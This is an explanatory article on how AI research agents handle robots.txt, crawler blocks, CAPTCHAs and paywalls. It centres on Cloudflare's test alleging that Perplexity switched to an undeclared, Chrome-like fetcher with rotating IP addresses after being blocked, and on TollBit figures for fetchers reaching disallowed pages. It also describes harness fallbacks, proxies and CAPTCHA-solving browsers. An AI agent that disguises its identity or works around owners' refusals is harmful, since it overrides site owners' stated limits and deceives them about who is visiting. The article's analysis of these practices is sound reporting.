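# How AI research agents get past CAPTCHAs, paywalls and crawler rules, and why

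## What stands between a research agent and a web page?

A research agent is a language model that answers a person's request by searching the web, opening pages and acting on what it finds, over many steps. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity all offer one. Many of the pages an agent could use belong to people who would rather keep machines out, who charge for access, or who depend on revenue from ads shown to human visitors. Their barriers range from a notice in a text file to a server that withholds an article until a subscriber logs in. Circumvention here means reaching the content despite a barrier or request meant to prevent it, whether or not doing so is legal.

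### One question, step by step

Suppose a person asks which members of a town council voted against a new reservoir, and why. The model has no network connection of its own. It produces text, and some of that text takes the form of a request for a tool: search for these words, open this page. The software around the model, known as the harness, carries the request out. The work then goes round in a loop:

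1. The model writes a search query. The harness passes it to a search service, which returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts.
2. The model picks a result, say the local newspaper's report of the meeting, and the harness sends a request for that page to the newspaper's server.
3. The server returns the page, or a refusal, or something in between, such as a test for human visitors or the first two paragraphs of the article.
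4. The harness turns whatever came back into text for the model, which reads it and chooses the next step: open another result, search again in other words, or write the answer.

A hard question can take dozens of rounds. The model receives only what the harness returns, so an error code, a CAPTCHA page and a truncated article may each arrive as a few lines of text, and the model has to infer from them that the site restricted access. After a refusal, the person still wants to know who voted against the reservoir, and the model still has steps left to find out.

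### Before the search: three kinds of automated visitor

The first barrier applies before anyone asks the question, because a search service can list the newspaper's report only if a program has already collected it. Google uses "crawler" for a program that discovers and scans websites automatically, and "fetcher" for one that typically makes a single request on behalf of a user. AI companies send three kinds of program to websites. Training crawlers collect text for building future models, search crawlers build the index behind a search service, and user-triggered fetchers open a page because a person has just asked an assistant something.

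In *Your site, your rules* (July 2026), Lee and Becker made much the same division for customers of Cloudflare, a security company that says it stands in front of more than 20% of web domains. Their categories are Training, Search and Agent, and Agent also covers AI systems that operate an ordinary browser. But they class Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot as serving both search and training, so a site owner who wants to refuse one use may have to refuse both.

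A research agent depends on two of these visitors. The search crawler determines what can appear in the search results, and the fetcher opens the page that the model picks. OpenAI warns site owners that a site that blocks its search crawler will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though it may still appear as a navigational link. If the newspaper has blocked the search crawler, its report is missing from the results, and the model continues with the other results without being notified of the omission.

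### robots.txt

Say that the report does appear. Before opening it, a harness can check the newspaper's robots.txt, a public text file in which a site's owner asks automated visitors to stay out of some or all pages. Three lines are enough:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

The first line covers every visitor that the file does not name elsewhere. The second is a request that they stay out of the archive, and the third exempts one folder inside it.

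Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in September 2022 as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. A compliant crawler obeys the group of rules that carries its name. If no group does, it obeys the group marked with an asterisk. (An owner who writes a separate group for one crawler therefore has to repeat the general rules there.) Where several rules fit an address, the crawler follows the longest match, which is why the free folder above stays open. An address that no rule fits is open too. The crawler should not rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours.

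The standard also covers failed requests for robots.txt. If the server reports an internal failure, with a code in the 500s, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed, although it may relax this after a long outage, for example 30 days. If the code is in the 400s, the range for missing files and refusals, the crawler may open anything on the site. A firewall that blocks a crawler from every file, including robots.txt, usually returns a code in the 400s, so a crawler that later gets through by another route could claim that it found no rules to follow. Anthropic warns site owners that blocking its crawlers' IP addresses may not secure a lasting opt-out, because the crawlers then cannot read robots.txt.

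The rules in robots.txt bind only operators who choose to follow them. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". They note that listing a closed path reveals its location to the public, and they advise owners who need real control to use a real security measure, such as a password. The newspaper's server will deliver the archived report even if a harness never checks robots.txt.

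The standard speaks of crawlers, and its example is a search engine that follows links from page to page. Whether it reaches a program that opens one page for one person is open to argument, and the companies' published positions differ:

| Company | Training crawler | Search crawler | User-triggered fetcher | Stated policy on robots.txt for that fetcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply", because a user starts the action |
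| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Follows the rules |
| Google | Googlebot, on Cloudflare's classification | Googlebot | Google-Agent, among others | Google: "generally ignore" the rules |

A rule in robots.txt also needs a name to refer to. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* reports that on 22 September 2026, Amazon's file named 99 distinct agents and closed the entire site to each of them. The file could not have listed Muse, Meta's new shopping agent, because Meta had published no name for it that a rule could use.

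A newer kind of robots.txt entry covers how content is used, not whether it can be accessed. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced plans to honour a shared entry against AI training, which an Anthropic employee had drafted. As Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* explains, the entry does not control crawling, so a newspaper that adds it has not asked research agents to stay away from the reservoir story.

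### Names, addresses and network blocks

The harness now sends its request with a user-agent string, a line of text meant to identify the program. ChatGPT-User's string starts like an ordinary browser's, then gives the fetcher's name and version. The newspaper, or a security company working for it, can check the string against a list and refuse the request, usually with the code 403, "Forbidden". Unlike a robots.txt rule, this network block withholds the article whether or not the program follows the site's rules.

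Blocking visitors by name works only if they identify themselves honestly. Cloudflare cautions in its developer documentation that "any HTTP client can send any User-Agent string", and Srinivasan (2026) likewise complains in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that any program can claim to be Chrome or Googlebot. A list of names will not catch an undeclared fetcher, which is one that does not identify itself as belonging to its operator, for example because it presents itself as an ordinary browser. In August 2025, Corral, Singhal and colleagues accused the answer engine Perplexity of using one (*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*).

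IP addresses give better evidence of who a visitor is. An IP address is the number a request comes from and the reply has to return to, so a visitor cannot simply make one up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish the addresses their programs use, and Google also lets site owners check the host name registered for an address. A newspaper can use these lists to confirm that a visitor calling itself Google-Agent comes from Google. The lists help much less with a visitor that gives no name and uses an unlisted address, because operators can send traffic through addresses they rent from others. Some operators have begun to sign their requests cryptographically, which gives stronger proof of identity but only helps with operators that want to identify themselves.

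Often nobody at the site has thought about research agents, and the default settings determine whether they get in. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's defaults for newly registered domains have blocked Training and Agent visitors from pages that display advertisements, while admitting Search visitors (Cloudflare, 2026). A newspaper that signed up the following week and never changed these settings would let a search crawler index an article that carries advertisements but block a research agent from fetching it.

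A server that receives too many requests in a short time may refuse them with the status code 429. A visitor that slows down will usually get its page. OpenAI tells advertisers to look for this code when its crawler fails on their sites, and notes that protection services also block legitimate crawlers by mistake.

### Bot checks

If a request passes the block list, the site may then run a bot check, which is a test meant to tell people from programs. The best-known form is the CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), in which the visitor might read distorted letters or pick out the photographs that contain a bus. The task is supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs, but this is less true now that some models can read images.

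Other checks show the visitor only a checkbox. The click itself proves very little, so the software also considers how the pointer moved to the box, what kind of browser sent the click and what the security company knows about the visitor's IP address. If the combination looks suspicious, it shows a puzzle. In an invisible check, a script on the page gathers similar evidence in the background, the security company turns it into a risk score, and the site's owner decides which scores lead to the page, a puzzle or a refusal. A plain fetcher tends to fail this check because it downloads the page's code without running the script, while an agent that drives a full browser does run it.

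Such a score draws on two kinds of evidence. A browser fingerprint is a set of technical properties of the browser and the machine, while a behavioural fingerprint records how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared the two on AI systems that operate real browsers. Browser fingerprints did little to distinguish agents when several shared the same one, but behaviour distinguished them from humans and from one another. In a case study, the researchers' detector caught all seven agents, while Cloudflare's caught one. The sample was small and the researchers were testing their own tool, but the result makes it plausible that an agent in a real browser will sometimes pass a check without any attempt to defeat it.

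Bot checks also stop visitors that the site's owner means to let in. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that verification prompts at Walmart interrupted Muse, although Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners and had not meant to stop it. Zillow, the property site, has acknowledged that its defences sometimes catch agents it permits. People who share a VPN, a service that pools many users' traffic behind a few addresses, are sometimes caught too. So a failed bot check is weak evidence of what the owner wants, and a block on a named agent is much stronger evidence, at least where the owner chose the block.

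### Paywalls

The newspaper may also sell subscriptions. With a client-side paywall, the server sends the full article, and a script in the reader's browser hides most of it behind an offer to subscribe. Publishers have accepted this arrangement partly because it lets search engines index the full text. An agent that reads the page's code therefore gets the whole article with one ordinary request, and the text that reaches the model may contain no sign of a paywall.

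A server-side paywall sends the full article only after the server has confirmed a subscription. Everyone else receives the headline and opening paragraph, so an agent can get the rest only through a subscriber's account or from a copy stored elsewhere. The agent may not need the article if the same information is public. For example, a council's minutes would record who voted against a reservoir, and reading them would not count as circumventing the paywall. It is less clear whether reading a stored copy of the article would.

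### Requests, obstacles and terms

*Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a September 2024 meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies, and sorts publishers' controls into two groups. Declarative mechanisms, which include robots.txt, labels embedded in the content and terms of service, state a preference. Active mechanisms, such as paywalls and blocks by address or user-agent string, restrict access. For research agents, it helps to treat terms of service separately from the other declarative mechanisms because a contract, unlike a request, binds the people who accepted it.

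Getting past a request takes no skill or effort. The program simply opens the page, and an observer can conclude only that its operator disregarded the owner's wish, never looked for it, or believed the rule was meant for someone else. Getting past a technical obstacle requires changing the visit itself, by using another name or address, passing a test, using a subscriber's login, or getting a copy from another place. Somebody or something has to make that change, and an investigator can in principle find out who or what did. A client-side paywall falls between the two because it is technical but may still let the text through to a program that has done nothing unusual.

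Contractual terms do not appear in the agent's loop. The page loads normally, and any breach is between the site and whoever agreed to its conditions. eBay's user agreement, for instance, prohibits agents from buying on a person's behalf without eBay's permission. Contractual and technical barriers can also combine. From the night of 20 September 2026, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon got a page stating that access by an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use. The page was a technical obstacle, and its text cited a contract. That contract binds the shopper who opened the account, as Search Engine Journal notes, and Meta is not a party to it.

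### Where a detour can start

In the reservoir example, if the newspaper's server returns a 403 error, what happens next can depend on a decision made in any of four places.

After reading the error, the model may decide what to do next. It can look for the council's minutes, report that it couldn't reach the article, or try another way to get the text. Trying another way is an instrumental step if the model does so because that helps complete the task, and not because anyone asked for it.

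A programmer can write a harness that retries a failed request, switches from a plain fetcher to a full browser, or falls back on a stored copy, all before the model receives anything. The model then reads the article as though the first request had worked. The harness code also normally determines whether the agent checks robots.txt.

Many developers rent the browser from an outside company, which can then shape how the agent appears to the sites it visits. Browser Use's *Claude Managed Agents*, a setup guide from one such company, lists proxies and CAPTCHA solving among the features of a cloud browser to which the model only sends commands. Browserbase's *Showing up on the web with agent identity* presents a rival service as a way for agents to be recognisable to sites over time. Lee and Becker observe that the bot visiting a site increasingly "isn't run by the company that built it", which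 makes it harder for the site's owner to know whom to complain to.

Company policy is the fourth place. A single policy can apply to millions of requests at once, and a company can change it without changing the model. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed wording from its documentation that said ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt. Anthropic commits its crawlers and fetchers to following robots.txt and states that it will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs on the sites it crawls. It deals separately with the hosted browsers that Claude operates for users. When an agent's action follows from such a policy, or from how a company built or configured the product, it is designed behaviour, regardless of the model's output.

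## What did Cloudflare find about Perplexity, and how did Perplexity answer?

Perplexity runs an answer engine, which searches the web for a user's question, opens some of the results and writes a reply with links to them. It declares two programs to site owners, a crawler called PerplexityBot and a fetcher called Perplexity-User, which opens pages in response to users' requests. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using an undeclared fetcher when a site blocked these two. Perplexity denied it. A developer and a magazine had made much the same complaint fourteen months earlier.

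### The complaints of June 2024

Robb Knight, a web developer, set up his server to refuse AI programs by name. He then published a post about blocking AI bots and asked Perplexity what the post was about. In his account, quoted by Gruber (2024), Perplexity returned a "perfect summary", including details it could not have guessed. The program that fetched the post identified itself as Chrome on Windows 10, and its IP address did not appear to be in the ranges Perplexity had published, so Knight could not block it by name or address.

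Knight installed the same block at MacStories, a technology site he was helping. According to MacStories' *Wired Confirms Perplexity Is Bypassing Efforts by Websites*, OpenAI's product then returned an error, as the editors had expected, but Perplexity still reached the site. WIRED reporters put up a new website and asked Perplexity's chatbot to summarise it. Their server immediately logged a visit from an unlisted IP address that Knight had already seen in his own test. The same address had visited sites owned by Condé Nast, WIRED's publisher, at least 822 times in three months. A Condé Nast engineer called that a "massive undercount" because the company keeps only a fraction of its logs.

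heise online's *Crawler without limits* reported that Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, at first said only that WIRED had misunderstood how Perplexity and the web work. He later said in an interview for Fast Company Middle East's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas responds to plagiarism and infringement accusations* that Perplexity did not ignore robots.txt. He said it used outside companies' crawlers as well as its own, and that the crawler WIRED had caught belonged to a provider he could not name because of a non-disclosure agreement. When the interviewer asked whether Perplexity had told this provider to stop crawling WIRED, he answered, "It's complicated." He also said that robots.txt is "not a legal framework".

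WIRED had traced the visits to an Amazon server, and Amazon confirmed it was reviewing the claims, according to ABC News' *Amazon is reviewing whether Perplexity AI improperly scraped online content*.

### Cloudflare's test

Cloudflare's own investigation began with complaints from customers. They had closed their sites to Perplexity in robots.txt and had added firewall rules that refused both PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. They could see the refusals working, and yet Perplexity could still get at their content. Corral and colleagues confirmed that the blocks were in force on the pages concerned, and then ran a test on sites of their own:

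1. They bought several new domains. No search engine had indexed them, and the team took care that nobody could discover them by public means.
2. On these domains they placed a robots.txt file asking every automated visitor to stay out of the entire site.
3. They added firewall rules that refused Perplexity's declared programs.
4. They asked Perplexity questions about the domains and watched which requests arrived.

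Perplexity described in detail what the closed sites contained. The requests came under two identities. One was the declared Perplexity-User string, which names the fetcher and links to a page about it. The other was the string of an ordinary copy of Chrome on macOS, which doesn't mention Perplexity. Corral and colleagues saw this second string when the site had blocked the declared program. They also write that Perplexity ignored robots.txt and sometimes never requested it.

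The Chrome-like visitor switched among many IP addresses, none of them on Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare also saw its requests arrive from different networks. It could tell them apart by their ASNs, the numbers that identify each large network and the organisation that runs it. A site owner cannot stop such a visitor by blocking one address, or even one hosting company's whole network.

Cloudflare reports the same activity on tens of thousands of domains. It puts the undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day and the declared traffic of Perplexity-User at 20 to 25 million. On those figures, undeclared requests made up between about 11% and 23% of the combined total. Cloudflare identified them with a fingerprint built from machine learning and network signals, but did not publish the fingerprint's details.

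Cloudflare then blocked the undeclared fetcher as well. Perplexity still answered, but it drew on other sources, and its answers were less specific and lacked details from the original pages. The undeclared fetcher also failed Cloudflare's managed challenges, the bot checks that a customer can place in front of a page. It had got past only a robots.txt request not to crawl and a block on two crawler names. Customers were already protected against it if their sites challenged suspicious visitors or blocked those that Cloudflare's software scored as bots.

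For comparison, Corral and colleagues put ChatGPT through the same test. ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt, found that the file closed the site, and stopped. The team then removed the rule from robots.txt and served a block page instead, and ChatGPT stopped again. In neither case did they see a second attempt under another name. MacStories had noticed the same contrast between the two products in 2024, on a smaller scale and with no product of its own to sell against crawlers. So an answer engine can take a refusal as final and still be a working product, at least on the days when these people looked. (OpenAI loosened its published wording on robots.txt four months after Cloudflare's test, which says nothing either way about block pages.)

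The comparison with ChatGPT is not quite even, because ChatGPT encountered the robots.txt rule and the block page separately, while Corral and colleagues describe no run in which Perplexity encountered only one of them. They attribute Perplexity's change of identity to the network block, probably correctly, since a program that never reads robots.txt would not change its identity because of it. A run with only the firewall rules would have shown this more clearly.

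Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, which are automated visitors it recognises as identifying themselves and following site owners' rules. It also added the undeclared fetcher's signature to the rule that customers, including those on the free plan, use to block AI crawlers.

### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity's first response was to deny Cloudflare's claims. Spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told TechCrunch that Cloudflare's post was a "sales pitch", that its screenshots showed "that no content was accessed", and that the bot it named "isn't even ours", according to CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers*. ITPro's *Perplexity hits back at Cloudflare amid claims of website 'stealth crawling'* reports that the company told The Verge the post was a "publicity stunt" and contained many misunderstandings.

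Perplexity published a long answer, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), within about a day. It makes two arguments, one about what the company's software is and one about whose traffic Cloudflare had measured.

Perplexity argued that an assistant differs from a crawler. A crawler visits millions of pages to fill a database, whether or not anyone has asked for them, while Perplexity's fetcher opens a page when a user asks for something, such as the latest reviews of a new restaurant, and immediately uses the text to answer. The company said it neither stores what the fetcher reads nor trains models on it. It compared the fetcher to a human assistant who looks something up and to Google's user-triggered fetchers, which also put the user's request ahead of robots.txt. Perplexity wrote that if any automated tool that serves a person is suspect, then so are email clients and web browsers. It warned of a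 "two-tiered internet" in which people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of their tools. As an example, it described someone who uses an assistant to research a medical condition and loses the information because a security company has mistaken the assistant for a scraper.

Perplexity said that the 20 to 25 million declared requests were users' requests, not scraping. It said Cloudflare had wrongly attributed the 3 to 6 million others to it, and that they were unrelated traffic from Browserbase, a company that rents cloud browsers to developers. Perplexity acknowledged using Browserbase, but only occasionally and "for highly specialized tasks", which came to fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If both companies' numbers are correct, Perplexity made at most 1.5% of the disputed requests.

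In the rest of its reply, Perplexity attacked Cloudflare's competence and motives. It said Cloudflare had either picked a well-known customer to get publicity or made a basic error in analysing traffic. Perplexity added that Cloudflare's diagram of its workflow bore no resemblance to how the product works, that Cloudflare had obscured its method, and that it had declined to answer questions that would have helped Perplexity's engineers understand the findings. Corral and colleagues do not mention asking Perplexity about their results before publishing them.

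### Does the reply meet the accusation?

Commentators disagreed about Perplexity's reply. Roger Montti, who writes about search for Search Engine Journal, wrote that Perplexity "makes a strong case" that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic because it had misunderstood the technology. John Gruber, who had publicised Knight's findings the year before, wrote in Daring Fireball's *Cloudflare* (2025) that nothing in the reply tries to explain why a generic browser identity should appear once a site has refused the declared one. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* likewise argued that Perplexity had reframed the central claim without disputing it, and a column in Fast Company Middle East pointed out that the company never denied bypassing robots.txt and instead called it justified.

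The last two readings fit the accusation that Perplexity ignored robots.txt better than the accusation that it disguised its crawler. Perplexity openly defended opening pages that robots.txt disallows, but instead of defending the disguise, it said that nearly all of the disguised traffic belonged to others. Harrison (2025), in *Debating The Open Internet*, an analysis for the investment firm Contrary, errs in the opposite direction when he writes that Perplexity "clarified" that the bot was its own after all. Perplexity conceded only that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, and did not say whether Cloudflare saw any of them on its test sites.

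Gruber's objection seems the right one to press, because the assistant argument covers only part of what Cloudflare described. Even if robots.txt was written for crawlers and a fetcher acting for one person need not obey it, the customers who complained had also set their servers to refuse Perplexity-User by name, so that refusal must have been meant for the fetcher. An assistant with a good case for access could make it while identifying itself.

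Some users disagree even with this. Harrison quotes one who thinks it "appropriate to use a UA string that looks like a browser client" when software retrieves a page for a person, and another who asks why a language model that visits a site for him should be in a different legal category from his copy of Firefox. On that view nothing is disguised, because the user is the visitor and the software is his browser. The position is coherent, but Perplexity did not take it. The company publishes a name for its fetcher, which would serve no purpose if the fetcher were the user's browser. The wider dispute over whether such fetchers count as crawlers involves Google and OpenAI as much as Perplexity.

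### How far the evidence reaches

The new domains are the strongest part of Cloudflare's case. When an answer engine describes an established website, its information could come from a search index, the model's training data, a stored copy or another site that quoted the page. Using a domain bought for the test, with no index entry and no public trace, rules out nearly all of these sources. If Perplexity gave details of such a site, some program had read it and passed the text to Perplexity, most likely just after the question arrived. WIRED's new website worked on the same principle.

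Dwyer's remark that no content was accessed directly contradicts this. Outsiders cannot fully settle the point because Corral and colleagues published screenshots and a description, but not the number of domains, the number of questions or the server logs. But in its longer reply, Perplexity made other complaints and did not repeat the remark or otherwise explain how it knew what was on the test sites.

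Misattributed traffic does not explain the test results. Even if Cloudflare was wrong about all but the 45,000 daily requests that Perplexity admits to, a handful of test requests would fit easily within that number. The test sites had no ordinary visitors, so another Browserbase customer would have had no reason to visit them just when Cloudflare's staff were questioning Perplexity. Another customer's visit also would not have put the site's text into Perplexity's answer. Perplexity does not explain in its reply what the "highly specialized tasks" are. They could well include opening pages that block its ordinary fetcher, in which case the reply and the test results would both be true.

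The change in Perplexity's answers after Cloudflare blocked the undeclared fetcher supports the same conclusion. The answers lost their earlier detail, so the traffic Cloudflare had learned to recognise included requests that had been supplying Perplexity with information.

Cloudflare's case that this traffic belonged to Perplexity alone is much weaker. If its signature matched every browser in Browserbase's service, the test sites would have shown the same result, because the signature would have blocked Perplexity's rented browsers along with everyone else's. Cloudflare would also have attributed millions of other customers' requests to Perplexity. This is a realistic possibility. *FP-Agent* later found that browser fingerprints did little to tell agents apart when several of them shared the same one, and customers of one cloud-browser company may well share one. The Chrome string doesn't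 show whose traffic it was either. Cloudflare's figures of 3 to 6 million requests and tens of thousands of domains depend on a private fingerprint that nobody outside the company can check. Perplexity's alternative explanation relies on a figure from its own accounts that only Perplexity and Browserbase can check. Browserbase's billing records would probably resolve the dispute.

| Claim | Support | What Perplexity said about it |
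|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's product described sites closed to it | New domains, with screenshots; WIRED's and Knight's tests in 2024 | Spokesperson: no content was accessed. The long reply is silent |
| The text came through a browser that did not name Perplexity | Requests seen during the test; vaguer answers once Cloudflare blocked that browser | "Isn't even ours"; later, occasional use of Browserbase |
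| This happened 3 to 6 million times a day | Cloudflare's unpublished fingerprint | Browserbase's other customers made the requests |
| Perplexity opens pages despite robots.txt | The test; customers' complaints | Justified, because a user asked |

The 2024 reports strengthen the first two rows. Knight, WIRED and Cloudflare each asked Perplexity about a page or site they controlled, and each traced the visit to an address that Perplexity had not listed. Knight and WIRED had nothing to sell to site owners, though WIRED's publisher had its own interest in keeping its articles from being summarised. The crawler was disguised as Chrome on Windows in Knight's logs and as Chrome on macOS in Cloudflare's, so the two may not have been the same software. Both times Perplexity pointed to an outside company. Srinivas's account was at least compatible with the observations, since he accepted that the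 visits served Perplexity's product and denied only that Perplexity owned the crawler. Who owns the crawler matters little to a site owner if the text ends up in the same answer.

Cloudflare had commercial reasons to publicise its findings. On 1 July 2025 it had announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. It had also opened a pay-per-crawl programme, in which domain owners set a flat price per request, according to Columbia Journalism Review. An AI company could avoid that charge if its crawler passed for Chrome. The post about Perplexity appeared five weeks later, referred to the July announcement and listed the Cloudflare products that would stop the fetcher. In comments quoted by Beebom, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, promoted the post by likening some "supposedly 'reputable'" AI companies to North Korean hackers and calling for people to "name,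 shame, and hard block them". One company that helps clients appear in AI search results, cited by Harrison, accused Cloudflare of wanting to be the web's "toll collector".

Perplexity had more to lose from the accusation than Cloudflare had to gain. Nolan (2025), in *Perplexity, the $18 billion AI ‘answer machine,’ wants to play nice*, gave the company's value as $18 billion three weeks after the dispute, when publishers were already suing it. Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity AI Top Lawyer Bristles at Reddit, Amazon Litigation* notes that Perplexity, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, does not train chatbots; the copyright claims against it concern how it processes other people's content for its answers. Such a product gets worse with each site that successfully blocks it, as Cloudflare's test showed when the answers became vague. Publishers get little in return for allowing it access. WIRED's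 records, quoted by MacStories, show 1,265 visits referred by Perplexity in May 2024, when the site had an estimated 20 million page views.

This is a reason to give the totals less weight, though it doesn't make the server logs or the Browserbase figure false. Evidence that either side would have found hard to invent deserves more weight, such as a test that anyone with a spare domain could have repeated that week.

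### Who or what made the switch?

Cloudflare could see the requests that reached its servers and the answers its staff received, but not what happened in between, inside Perplexity's systems or those of a company Perplexity hired. The model may have read an error message and chosen a browser tool. The harness may have automatically sent any refused request to a second fetcher without passing the refusal to the model. Or Perplexity may have given the URL to an outside provider that identified itself as Chrome on every visit. In each case, Cloudflare's log would contain a refused request from Perplexity-User and then a successful one from something resembling Chrome. Corral and colleagues write that the fetcher rotated its IP addresses "in response to" the block, but this describes an order of events that a few lines of code could produce as easily as a model's decision could.

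Some hints suggest that the behaviour was a rule built into Perplexity's systems rather than a choice made by a model. Ben Werdmuller, commenting on Knight's findings in *Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent*, offered an engineer's guess that Perplexity's crawler probably used its proper name while on-demand fetches did not, to avoid being blocked. He did not think this excused the practice. Perplexity also attributed the behaviour to infrastructure, citing an unnamed crawling service in 2024 and a cloud browser for special tasks in 2025. A company normally has to arrange and pay for switching between networks in advance, whatever a model later does with the access.

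Harrison recounts an exchange from the 2024 episode in which the user asked the chatbot how it had read a page that robots.txt closed to it. The chatbot replied that if a site's robots.txt restricts content, "I cannot ethically access or summarize that content", and when pressed, it agreed that it should not have given the summary. The exchange also suggests that the model had received the page's text with no sign of the restriction, but this is thin evidence because language models' accounts of their own workings are unreliable.

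### Since August 2025

Corral and colleagues predicted that the behaviour would "almost certainly change" once they had published, which would make a repeat of the test hard to interpret. If a new experiment found no undeclared fetcher, Perplexity might have stopped using one, changed it so that it was no longer recognisable, or never had one on the scale alleged.

In 2024 Srinivas insisted that Perplexity was not ignoring robots.txt. A Japanese guide for site owners, *Perplexity robots.txt クロール検証手順* (AIUU, 2026), reports that by 30 August 2026 Perplexity's documentation said Perplexity-User might not follow robots.txt, on the reasoning that it is an agent and not a bot. The guide recommends that owners compare their robots.txt with their access logs, which will reveal a fetcher that identifies itself and ignores the file but will not readily reveal one that calls itself Chrome.

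Cloudflare has since moved closer to the distinction Perplexity drew. In 2025, Corral and colleagues called everything they had caught a crawler, including Perplexity-User. Cloudflare's *내 사이트, 내 규칙*, the Korean version of its July 2026 announcement, puts fetchers such as ChatGPT-User in a separate Agent class. Site owners can still refuse the whole class.

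## How often do AI fetchers open pages closed to them, and do they count as crawlers?

Cloudflare tested one company's fetcher on a few domains. Published rates covering many more sites range from a few per cent to nearly half, partly because they use different denominators. AI companies also disagree about whether opening a disallowed page to answer a user's question is a violation.

### TollBit's figures

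TollBit, a company that monitors bots on publishers' sites, has published counts since the last quarter of 2024. It sells a paywall for bots and licensed access to publishers' pages, so it stands to gain if publishers stop relying on robots.txt. Its *State of the Bots* (2026), titled "The Bad Bots", covers the first half of 2026 and includes a section on robots.txt and "the Bypassing Problem".

The sample has 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers on the European sites reached addresses the owners had disallowed. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, regardless of what the fetcher's operator has promised.

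Taken literally, the figure means that 15% of the fetchers TollBit recognised on these sites opened a disallowed page at least once. But it could plausibly mean 15% of the fetchers' requests, since TollBit's earlier editions gave shares of requests. Neither Search Engine Journal nor PPC Land's *15 of ai page fetchers in europe reached disallowed urls tollbit finds*, which relays the same figures, gives the number of fetchers or requests behind the percentage.

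In TollBit's data, bots ignored robots.txt nearly three times as often at the median European site as at North American sites. The cause isn't settled, and the result may not hold elsewhere. Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news-media association INMA, told Digiday that the mix of publishers among TollBit's customers could be one cause. Cloudflare and DataDome, a bot-blocking company, don't see the gap in their own traffic data, but the data they described to Digiday measure bot volume rather than compliance with robots.txt.

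Most of the European bypasses came from a few programs. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed them by name. ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites, and more sites disallow it than any other fetcher. Few European sites have rules for the newer fetchers. Only 9% disallow Claude-User and 13% disallow Perplexity-User, compared with 26% for each in North America.

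The share of sites that disallow a given AI program varies a great deal with the kind of site. *State of Web Access 2026*, from Zyte, a company that sells web scraping, covers 11,100 landing pages, 8,419 of them with a valid robots.txt file. It puts the share disallowing ChatGPT-User at 4.3% and Bytespider at 5.5%. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 38.5% of the sites it crawled disallow Bytespider. IPTC sets technical standards for the news industry, and news publishers have been among the most eager to refuse AI programs.

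### What the percentages divide by

Suppose a fetcher makes 1,000 requests in a month. Ten sites in the sample disallow it, and 40 of its requests go to disallowed pages on five of those ten. The same month of traffic supports several headlines:

| What someone wants to know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the fetcher's traffic goes to disallowed pages? | 40 of 1,000 requests | 4% |
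| On how many of the sites that disallow it does it open such pages? | 5 of 10 sites | 50% |
| How many fetchers do this at all, if it is the only one of seven? | 1 of 7 fetchers | 14% |

All three results are correct. The "nearly half" figures for ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot are shares of sites, like the 50% here. One request is enough to add a site to the count, so the figures don't mean that half of these programs' requests are disallowed.

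Suppose this fetcher never reads robots.txt and requests whatever pages its users' questions require. Then 4% of its requests reach disallowed pages because 4% of the pages its users need are disallowed, and it misses the other five sites because nobody asked about them that month. If a popular newspaper adds a rule against the fetcher, both percentages may rise although the program has not changed. Both would be zero for a fetcher that obeyed every rule, so a rate well above zero is good evidence that a program does not reliably obey. But the exact rate depends as much on publishers and users as on the program.

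Low rates are harder to interpret. A fetcher with few users will reach few disallowed sites even if it ignores every rule. PPC Land points out that a fetcher cannot break a rule that nobody has written, so a newer program's clean record may only reflect that few site owners have heard of it. (Rules addressed to every visitor would still cover it, but a count restricted to sites that name the fetcher leaves those out.)

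The same caution applies to the trend. TollBit found that AI bots bypassed robots.txt in 3.3% of their requests in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. For the last quarter of 2025, Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* gives TollBit's figure as 30% of all AI bot requests, and 42% for ChatGPT-User. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) counted more than 26 million AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt in March 2025.

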